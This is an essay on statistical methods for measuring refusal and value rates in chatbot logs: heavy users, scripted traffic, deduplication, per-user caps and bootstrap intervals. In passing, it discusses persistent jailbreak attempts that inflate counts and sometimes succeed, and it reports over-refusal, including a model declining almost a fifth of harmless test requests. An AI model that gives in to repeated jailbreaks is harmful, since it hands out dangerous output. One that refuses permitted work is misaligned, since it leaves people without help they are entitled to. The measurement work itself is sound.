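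The filter also changes how much each user counts. It removes many conversations from someone who uses Claude to check code, but probably keeps nearly all of those from someone who writes erotica. If an account supplied 70 of the 700,000 conversations and all 70 were subjective, its share would rise from 0.010 to 0.023 percent. This gives more weight to heavy users who write fiction, and Claude resists unusually often in fiction. It strongly resisted in 9.4 percent of creative writing conversations, compared with 0.7 percent of those about software development. The most common pairing of values during strong resistance was a user expressing "creative freedom" and Claude expressing "ethical boundaries".

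The mix of tasks can also distort comparisons between models. Huang and colleagues found strong resistance in 9.5 percent of subjective conversations with Claude 3 Opus, but only 2.1 percent of those with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They describe Opus as more "values-laden", even for similar tasks. For strong resistance, their figures point the other way:

| Subjective conversations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
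|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Opus resisted less often than Sonnet in both of the tasks compared, so Opus's higher overall rate must come from other tasks or from differences in how often people brought each task to the two models. The Opus figure also rests on only about 880 conversations with strong resistance, and a few dozen persistent accounts could have produced many of them.

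### Refusal rates in the public logs

Refusals are uncommon in the public logs, but published rates vary widely. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that about 2.5 percent of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M were refusals, and fewer than 1 percent in WildChat. They drew samples of 1,000 turns, grouped the replies by meaning, and looked for groups made up of refusals. In a sample of 1,000, a rate of 2.5 percent is 25 refusals, so its margin of error is about one percentage point. The method works best for stock phrases and may miss replies that answer part of a request and omit the rest without saying so.

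Kireyev's rates are several times higher. A language model judged each reply, with a second one filling in where OpenAI's content filter blocked the first:

| Log | Model | Refusals, as a share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Llama-2-13B-chat | 21.8% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Vicuna-13B | 9.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | GPT-4 | 8.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Vicuna-33B | 6.3% |
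| WildChat, general sample | GPT-4o mini | 5.7% |
| WildChat, general sample | GPT-4o | 4.2% |
| WildChat, general sample | GPT-4.1 mini | 1.9% |

The samples explain part of the difference. Kireyev used only English conversations, left out LMSYS-Chat-1M's side-by-side contests, and used the full WildChat log, including flagged conversations. The definition of a refusal probably matters too, because Kireyev's includes replies in which the model says it lacks the ability to do something. Where both judges gave a verdict, they disagreed on 11 percent of first replies, which is more than most of the refusal rates in the table. For GPT-4o mini's general sample, the second judge judged that the model had complied in 82 percent of the conversations the study had counted as refused, perhaps because that model often declines softly and then offers something else.

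Comparing refusal rates from studies that measured different things can create an error as large as the effect of heavy users. If the refusal rate in one log is 2 percent per user and 4 percent per conversation, the difference shows something about how concentrated refusals are among heavy users. But the difference between the 2 percent reported by Liu and colleagues and the 8 percent reported by Kireyev is mostly due to what each study measured.

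Safety test results should not be used as estimates of rates in logs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the company's new open-weight model, averaged across conversation turns and categories of harm. Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. It therefore failed to comply with almost a fifth of the harmless requests, a far higher share than one would expect in ordinary use. Because the averages cover categories of harm, the harmless requests presumably resembled harmful ones, which most requests from real users do not.

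### What lowers the count

Several things push the count of refusals and boundary-related values down, and in some logs they may outweigh the effect of persistent users.

Templated prompts for routine tasks probably lower WildChat-4.8M's refusal rate. Many of these tasks are fairly objective, so a subjectivity filter would probably remove some of these conversations. Removing them could also raise the refusal rate among the conversations that remain.

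When a jailbreak works, the model writes what the user wanted, and the extraction may record a value that Anthropic would never have chosen for Claude. Huang and colleagues found "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation" among Claude's values and passed the possible jailbreaks to Anthropic's safety teams. Each occurred less than 0.16 percent of the time, and most such values about 0.01 percent. In a sample of 308,210 conversations, 0.01 percent is only about 31 conversations, which one determined user could produce in a week.

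A user who makes many jailbreak attempts can inflate the counts of opposing values. If half of the attempts fail, the failures may add to the count for "ethical boundaries" and the successes to the count for "dominance". Success may also encourage longer conversations. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a model for complying with an inappropriate request, and that some did so to get it to produce more.

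A reply that says only "I can't help with that" gives the extraction little to label. In 2 percent of Li and colleagues' tests, a safety filter blocked the request, so there was no reply to label. A company that relies more on such filters could refuse more requests while its models appear to express fewer boundary-related values.

Kireyev's results are compatible with many refused users giving up for good. Those who leave after one conversation count only once in a per-conversation rate, so the rate understates how often a typical user gets refused. Companies also ban some users who break their rules, which prevents them from adding more conversations unless they open new accounts.

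### How large the inflation is in company logs

None of the value studies discussed here reports how common each value is per user, and neither does the dataset Anthropic released with "Values in the Wild". So we don't know whether, or by how much, heavy users inflate the counts of boundary-related values in Claude's logs.

The privacy rules made the question harder to answer even for Anthropic's researchers. Their tool gave totals for groups of conversations, and by default they could relate only two features at a time, such as Claude's values and the task. To study how Claude's values, the user's values and the type of response varied together, they had to draw a new sample of 1.5 million conversations and process each type of response separately. A breakdown by user would need a similar extra step.

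The missing information comes down to one number. Dividing the per-conversation rate by the per-user rate gives:

inflation = mean(n × p) / (mean(n) × mean(p))

Here n is a user's number of conversations and p is the share of them with the feature, such as a refusal. The ratio is the average number of conversations per user, weighted by p, divided by the unweighted average. It measures how much more active users who meet refusals are than the average user.

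"Values in the Wild" reports strong resistance in 3.0 percent of subjective conversations, but the per-user rate could be higher or lower. It would be 1.0 percent if the users who met strong resistance had three times as many subjective conversations as average, and 6.0 percent if they had half as many because they left after a refusal.

WildChat's jailbreakers suggest a ratio above one, but they used a free, anonymous site with no accounts to lose, whereas Claude.ai requires an account that Anthropic can close. Anyone with access to the full WildChat log could now calculate its ratio for refusals. Kireyev has released refusal labels for more than 350,000 conversations, about 210,000 of them from WildChat, and the log includes a hashed IP address for each of the WildChat conversations. Only Anthropic has the data to calculate the ratio for Claude.

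## Deciding what to remove, cap or report separately

An analyst who has found scripts, copied prompts and heavy users in a log can remove them, limit how much they count, or keep them and report them separately. In the invented log of 4,900 light users, 99 heavy users and one script that the model never refuses, the choice changes the refusal rate almost fourfold:

| Treatment | Conversations kept | Refusal rate |
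|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10,000 | 3.46% |
| Remove the script | 7,870 | 4.40% |
| Collapse the script's copies into one conversation | 7,871 | 4.40% |
| Keep at most five conversations per account, chosen at random | 5,400 | 1.82% |
| Keep one conversation per account, chosen at random | 5,000 | 1.18% |
| Report each group separately | 10,000 | 1% light users, 10% heavy users, 0% script |

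Removing only some of the unusual traffic can widen the gap between the per-conversation and per-user refusal rates. Removing the script widens it from 2.28 to 3.22 percentage points, because the script's harmless prompts had been offsetting some of the heavy users' refusals. The per-user rate stays at about 1.18 percent either way. If the model had always refused the script, removing it would have narrowed the gap instead, by cutting the per-conversation rate from 24.76 to 4.40 percent.

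It makes sense to deal with scripts before applying caps, because caps depend on knowing who the users are. If the script used a new address for each prompt, a cap of one conversation per address would keep all 2,130 of its conversations, and the rate would be 0.83 percent instead of 1.18 percent.

### Removing scripts

Removing scripted traffic makes sense when the question is how a model treats people. The main risk is also removing people who repeat themselves. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* reduced this risk by removing a conversation only if its first seven words opened at least 50 conversations and its first twelve words opened at least 15. Someone who begins with "I want you to act as a" and continues in an unusual way would stay in the data.

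*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trained models to imitate users, counted seven-word sequences in WildChat's opening prompts, and its researchers read the most frequent patterns before deciding what to remove. One template appeared in 81,196 conversations, about 8 percent of even the full first release.

A stricter rule can misclassify persistent people as programs. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) searched each WildChat address's messages for repeated passages of 120 characters. It labeled an address as scripted if one passage appeared in at least eight messages, or in at least five if the repetition was more extensive. This removed 5,777 addresses, about 6 percent of the total. But WildChat's users of the Narotica jailbreak prompt sent it 18.5 times each on average, so this rule would probably label many of them as scripts. Losing them was acceptable in a study of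 users' personal preferences, but it wouldn't be in a study of refusals.

The analyst should check a filter by reading a random sample of the conversations it removed and calculating their refusal rate. A high rate may mean that the filter caught jailbreakers. Large daily spikes in the remaining conversations suggest that it missed scripts, which is why Hicke and Tomlinson relied on a date cutoff instead.

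### Collapsing duplicates

Keeping one copy of each prompt shows how a model responds to different requests, regardless of how often people make them. The analyst then needs a rule for copies that received different replies. In Kireyev's example, ten WildChat conversations opened with the same cartoon request, and the model refused nine of them. Keeping one copy records either a refusal or an answer, while averaging uses all ten replies and gives a refusal rate of 0.9.

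Some rules for choosing which duplicate conversation to keep favor answers over refusals. *MemBubble* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's memory affects the variety of its replies, grouped conversations whose opening messages shared the first 200 characters, then kept the conversation with the most messages in each group. Users often stop after a refusal, so the longest conversation is more likely to be one where the model helped.

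Removing duplicates by matching whole conversations can also remove too many refusals. Models often refuse in stock phrases, so two people who paste the same jailbreak prompt may get the same one-line reply, and one of their conversations will be removed as a duplicate. If the model writes each of them a story instead, the conversations will differ and both will be kept.

The effect of collapsing duplicates depends on what heavy users repeat. Suppose each heavy user's three refused conversations in the invented log are copies of one prompt. Collapsing these copies, along with the script's, leaves 148 refusals in 7,673 conversations, a rate of 1.93 percent. If each heavy user's 27 answered conversations are the copies, the rate is 6.53 percent. Publishing the rate before and after collapsing duplicates lets readers see how much it changes.

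### Capping conversations per user

A cap keeps heavy users in the data but limits their influence. If c is the largest number of conversations allowed per user, the expected rate is approximately:

capped rate = Σ min(n, c) × p / Σ min(n, c)

A cap of one conversation per user gives the per-user refusal rate, and a cap above every user's total gives the per-conversation refusal rate. A cap between these is a compromise that describes neither the typical user nor the traffic, and there is no strong reason to prefer a cap of five to a cap of three.

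Calculating the rate at several caps is still a useful check, because the analyst has little reason to worry about heavy users if the rate hardly changes from one cap to the next. In the invented log, the rate rises from 1.18 percent at a cap of one to 1.51 at three, 1.82 at five, 2.51 at ten and 4.38 at thirty. With no cap it falls to 3.46, because the script's other 2,100 conversations are then included.

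A cutoff removes more data than a cap at the same limit, because it drops every conversation from anyone above the limit. Hicke and Tomlinson's limit of 161 conversations per address would remove only the script from the invented log, giving a rate of 4.40 percent. A limit of 20 would also remove all 99 heavy users, giving 1.00 percent, which is lower than the per-user rate.

*Edit Recommendation* (2026), which tested whether models can predict the changes users will ask for, combined cutoffs with a cap. It excluded WildChat-4.8M users who met any of these conditions:

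- sharing an address with at least three other users
- using an address with more than 300 conversations
- having more than six conversations per active day, or more than 200 in total
- writing in three or more languages
- having any conversation identical to another one in the log

It then kept three random conversations from each remaining user. This gives a varied set of examples, but the cutoffs probably remove many persistent jailbreakers before the cap applies.

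Analysts can also cap the number of conversations they sample from each day. To describe Copilot's overall traffic, Hicke and Tomlinson drew about 1,000 conversations from each of 183 days, so no single day could make up much more than half a percent of the sample, even if it contained a large burst of scripted traffic. A daily cap doesn't limit how much of the sample comes from someone who uses the chatbot heavily every day.

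### Keeping one conversation per user

Taking one random conversation from each user gives an estimate of the per-user rate. *AI Fiction in the Wild* did this when it measured how common fiction is in WildChat.

In the invented log, the method drops 2,871 of the heavy users' 2,970 conversations, and the result depends on which ones it happens to keep. Repeating the draw would usually give a rate between about 1.06 and 1.30 percent. Weighting each conversation by one divided by the number of conversations its user had gives 1.18 percent every time and discards nothing.

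Drawing one conversation is more attractive when labels are expensive. Labeling WildChat's English conversations for *AI Fiction in the Wild* cost almost $1,000 and took several days. A study that extracts values from every reply could cost much more.

The conversation kept for each person has to be chosen at random. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 people ask for something the model refuses 90 percent of the time, and they keep opening new conversations until it helps. Keeping each person's first conversation gives about nine refusals, keeping a random one gives about seven, and keeping the last gives none.

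### Reporting groups separately

An analyst can avoid choosing one set of weights by keeping all the conversations and reporting a rate for each group of users. Hicke and Tomlinson did this, grouping users by number of active days. Readers can then see which groups are refused more often. If the analyst also publishes the number of users and conversations in each group, readers can calculate an overall rate weighted by either one.

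A group's rate can be misleading if the group mixes different kinds of traffic. In the invented log, a group of all accounts with 30 or more conversations would include both the heavy users, whose rate is 10 percent, and the script, whose rate is zero. The combined rate would be 5.8 percent, which is not accurate for either. Rates for small groups are also uncertain. Hicke and Tomlinson's WildChat results were noisy for the most active users because few addresses were active on that many days.

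### Exclusions that remove refusals

Some studies exclude conversations that a study of refusals needs. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* left out adversarial conversations, explicit conversations and immediate refusals, which it attributes mostly to invalid input. A study of values that used the same sample would undercount boundary-related values.

Kireyev found that users sent another message after only 14 percent of opening refusals. If we treat the other 86 percent as immediate refusals with nothing further to study, removing them would cut the invented log's rate from 3.46 percent to about 0.5 percent.

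Keeping only conversations with at least two user messages has a similar effect. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* used this filter to model longer exchanges. In the *Invisible failures* sample, 37 percent of conversations had more than one user message. If the filter keeps 37 percent of all conversations but only 14 percent of those that open with a refusal, the share that open with a refusal falls by more than half. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different samples.

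Minimum activity rules can raise the refusal rate instead. After removing scripts, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* kept only users with at least three conversations and more than 15 messages, which reduced 92,557 users to 16,573. In the invented log, a minimum of three conversations would remove every light user. With the script also removed, the refusal rate would be 10 percent. The study also excluded people who seemed to use the model mainly for jailbreak attempts, which would lower the rate. It is hard to say which effect would be larger in WildChat.

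Anthropic's filter for subjective conversations in *Values in the Wild* probably raised the share of conversations with strong resistance. The exclusions in that study and in *Invisible failures* push the count of boundary-related values in opposite directions, which affects any comparison between the two.

### Equal draws and statistical controls

Anthropic's July 2026 study of Claude's values sampled equally from each model and language and controlled for what users asked. This design suits comparisons between models. Without equal sampling, a model popular in one language might seem to have different values only because of that language. Controlling for the task prevents a model with many fiction writers from looking more cautious only because fiction leads to more refusals. But this control depends on how narrow the task categories are. If "creative writing" covers both bedtime stories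 and erotica, a few persistent erotica users can still shift a model's average.

When a sample draws equal numbers from groups of different sizes, simple averages over the whole sample also don't describe ordinary traffic. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) kept one conversation segment per person, sorted the segments into groups, and drew equal numbers from each. One group made up 3.6 percent of the 18,383 available segments but 33.3 percent of the sample. To describe all 18,383 segments, an analyst has to weight each sampled segment by the number it represents.

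### The case for keeping heavy users

Some researchers object to treating heavy users as contamination. *AI Fiction in the Wild* presents WildChat's most prolific fiction writers as evidence of how real people use chatbots, and says similar users probably exist on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also cites the literary scholars Vadde and So, who consider the most active writers on a fan fiction site central to its community because their work fills the site and keeps readers coming back.

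Heavy users matter even more for safety. Someone trying to get dangerous instructions needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of working, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A per-user average would count that person as one user with a refusal rate near 95 percent, which looks reassuring. The company also pays for every reply and may have to review every flagged conversation, so its costs depend on the total number of conversations.

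These are good reasons to keep heavy users in the data, but not to let them determine a figure that readers will take to describe typical use. A per-user rate includes every heavy user but gives each the same weight as anyone else. The risk from persistent attackers needs its own measures, such as how many people made repeated attempts and how many eventually succeeded. The per-conversation refusal rate doesn't show this risk, because it counts one person's hundred attempts the same as a hundred people's single attempts.

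The argument is also weaker for public logs, where a busy address may belong to an office or a program. An analyst who wants to keep heavy users because they are real people needs some evidence for that.

### Checking how much one user matters

A simple test is to leave out one user at a time and recalculate the rate. In the invented log, leaving out any one heavy user changes the per-conversation rate by about 0.02 percentage points, while leaving out the script changes it by 0.94. The test can miss the combined effect of a group of similar users, so it works best alongside the capped rates.

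Confidence intervals should also reflect how few users there may be. One method is the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw users at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original log. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all of a user's conversations each time that user is drawn, then calculate the rate.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

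For the invented log's per-conversation rate, this gives an interval of roughly 2.3 to 4.7 percent if each heavy user received exactly three refusals. Treating all 10,000 conversations as independent gives 3.1 to 3.8 percent. The first interval is wider mostly because the script is missing from 37 percent of the draws and appears two or more times in 26 percent.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) shows how much such corrections can change a study's findings. The researchers tested 113 relationships between measures of a conversation and labels such as whether a reply was manipulative. When they treated every turn as independent, 65 relationships were significant. Only 35 remained significant after they allowed for similarities between turns, partly by resampling whole conversations.

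The 202 conversations in that study came from four people, one of whom supplied 79.1 percent of the turns. Resampling conversations doesn't account for this imbalance, so the researchers also resampled people and repeated the analysis with each person left out. But a sample of four people drawn with replacement omits the main contributor 32 percent of the time, and four people are too few for any method to produce a reliable interval for users in general.

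### What outsiders can ask of company figures

Outsiders usually can't run these checks on company logs, but they can ask companies to do so. One such arrangement was Anthropic's 2026 pilot, in which three research groups studied Claude conversations through summaries. Anthropic could review the groups' work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules. It has invited other researchers to register their interest.

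The pilot's tool can sort open-ended answers into categories, but Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different categories and advises against using them to measure how common a behavior is. For that, it recommends questions with fixed answers. These need a "none" option, because Claude will otherwise report something for every conversation. Asking "Did Claude refuse any part of the request?" should therefore give a more reliable refusal rate than asking "What limit did Claude set?"

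Anthropic doesn't publish the minimum size for a category, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users to protect privacy. A higher minimum would remove more categories that come from a handful of accounts, but it could also hide rare behaviors that matter for safety.

Anthropic also removed or edited categories that described how users got around Claude's safeguards, which directly affects studies of jailbreaking. Across the three studies, these made up 1.8 to 3.3 percent of the categories it reviewed and 3.0 to 4.3 percent of the conversations. It told the researchers which categories it had changed and why. The pilot also excluded business accounts on the Team and Enterprise plans and all use through the API, so its results describe only consumer use.

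Anthropic judged it impractical for someone to plant conversations to make a topic look more common, because the company announces the sampling period only afterwards. But heavy users can affect the results without knowing the period, since someone who makes the same request every day will have conversations in any period the company chooses.

In an earlier study, Anthropic checked for heavy users without revealing anyone's conversations. Its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that no main category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. Anthropic concludes that a small number of heavy users did not drive its results.

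This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because an average of 1.15 could mean that 99 users had one conversation each and one user had 16, or 14 percent of the total. Sampling also makes heavy users look less active without removing their influence. In a 1 percent sample of the invented log with its script removed, the heavy users who appear would also average about 1.15 conversations each, but the expected refusal rate would still be 4.40 percent.

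Outsiders could therefore ask a company for:

- the refusal rate per conversation and per user, calculated from the same sample
- the share of all conversations, and of refused ones, that came from the most active 1 percent of accounts in the full log
- the number of conversations it removed before and after sampling, with the reasons
- the minimum number of users in each published category
- the model that assigned the labels

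The last request matters because a model may be used to label its own replies. The Decoder reports that the July 2026 values study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to assign the labels and also compared Sonnet 4.6 with two other Claude models.

A company could publish all of these figures without releasing any conversations. OpenAI has already published rates of possible mental health emergencies by both user and message. Anthropic's tool can attach computed features, such as the number of messages, to each conversation. In principle, it could also attach a broad measure of how active the account is, and then report refusal rates separately for light and heavy users.

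### A reporting checklist

A study of refusals or values in a conversation log should report the following, shown here with the invented log's figures:

| What to report | Invented log |
|---|---|
| How the study identified users | By account |
| Rate per conversation, with a 95% interval that allows for clustering by user | 3.46% (2.3–4.7%) |
| Rate per user, with the same kind of interval | 1.18% (0.9–1.5%) |
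| Share of conversations from the top 1% of users | 36% |
| Share of conversations from templates | 21.3%, all from one script |
| Exclusions and caps, with the rate before and after each | None applied; removing the script would give 4.40% |
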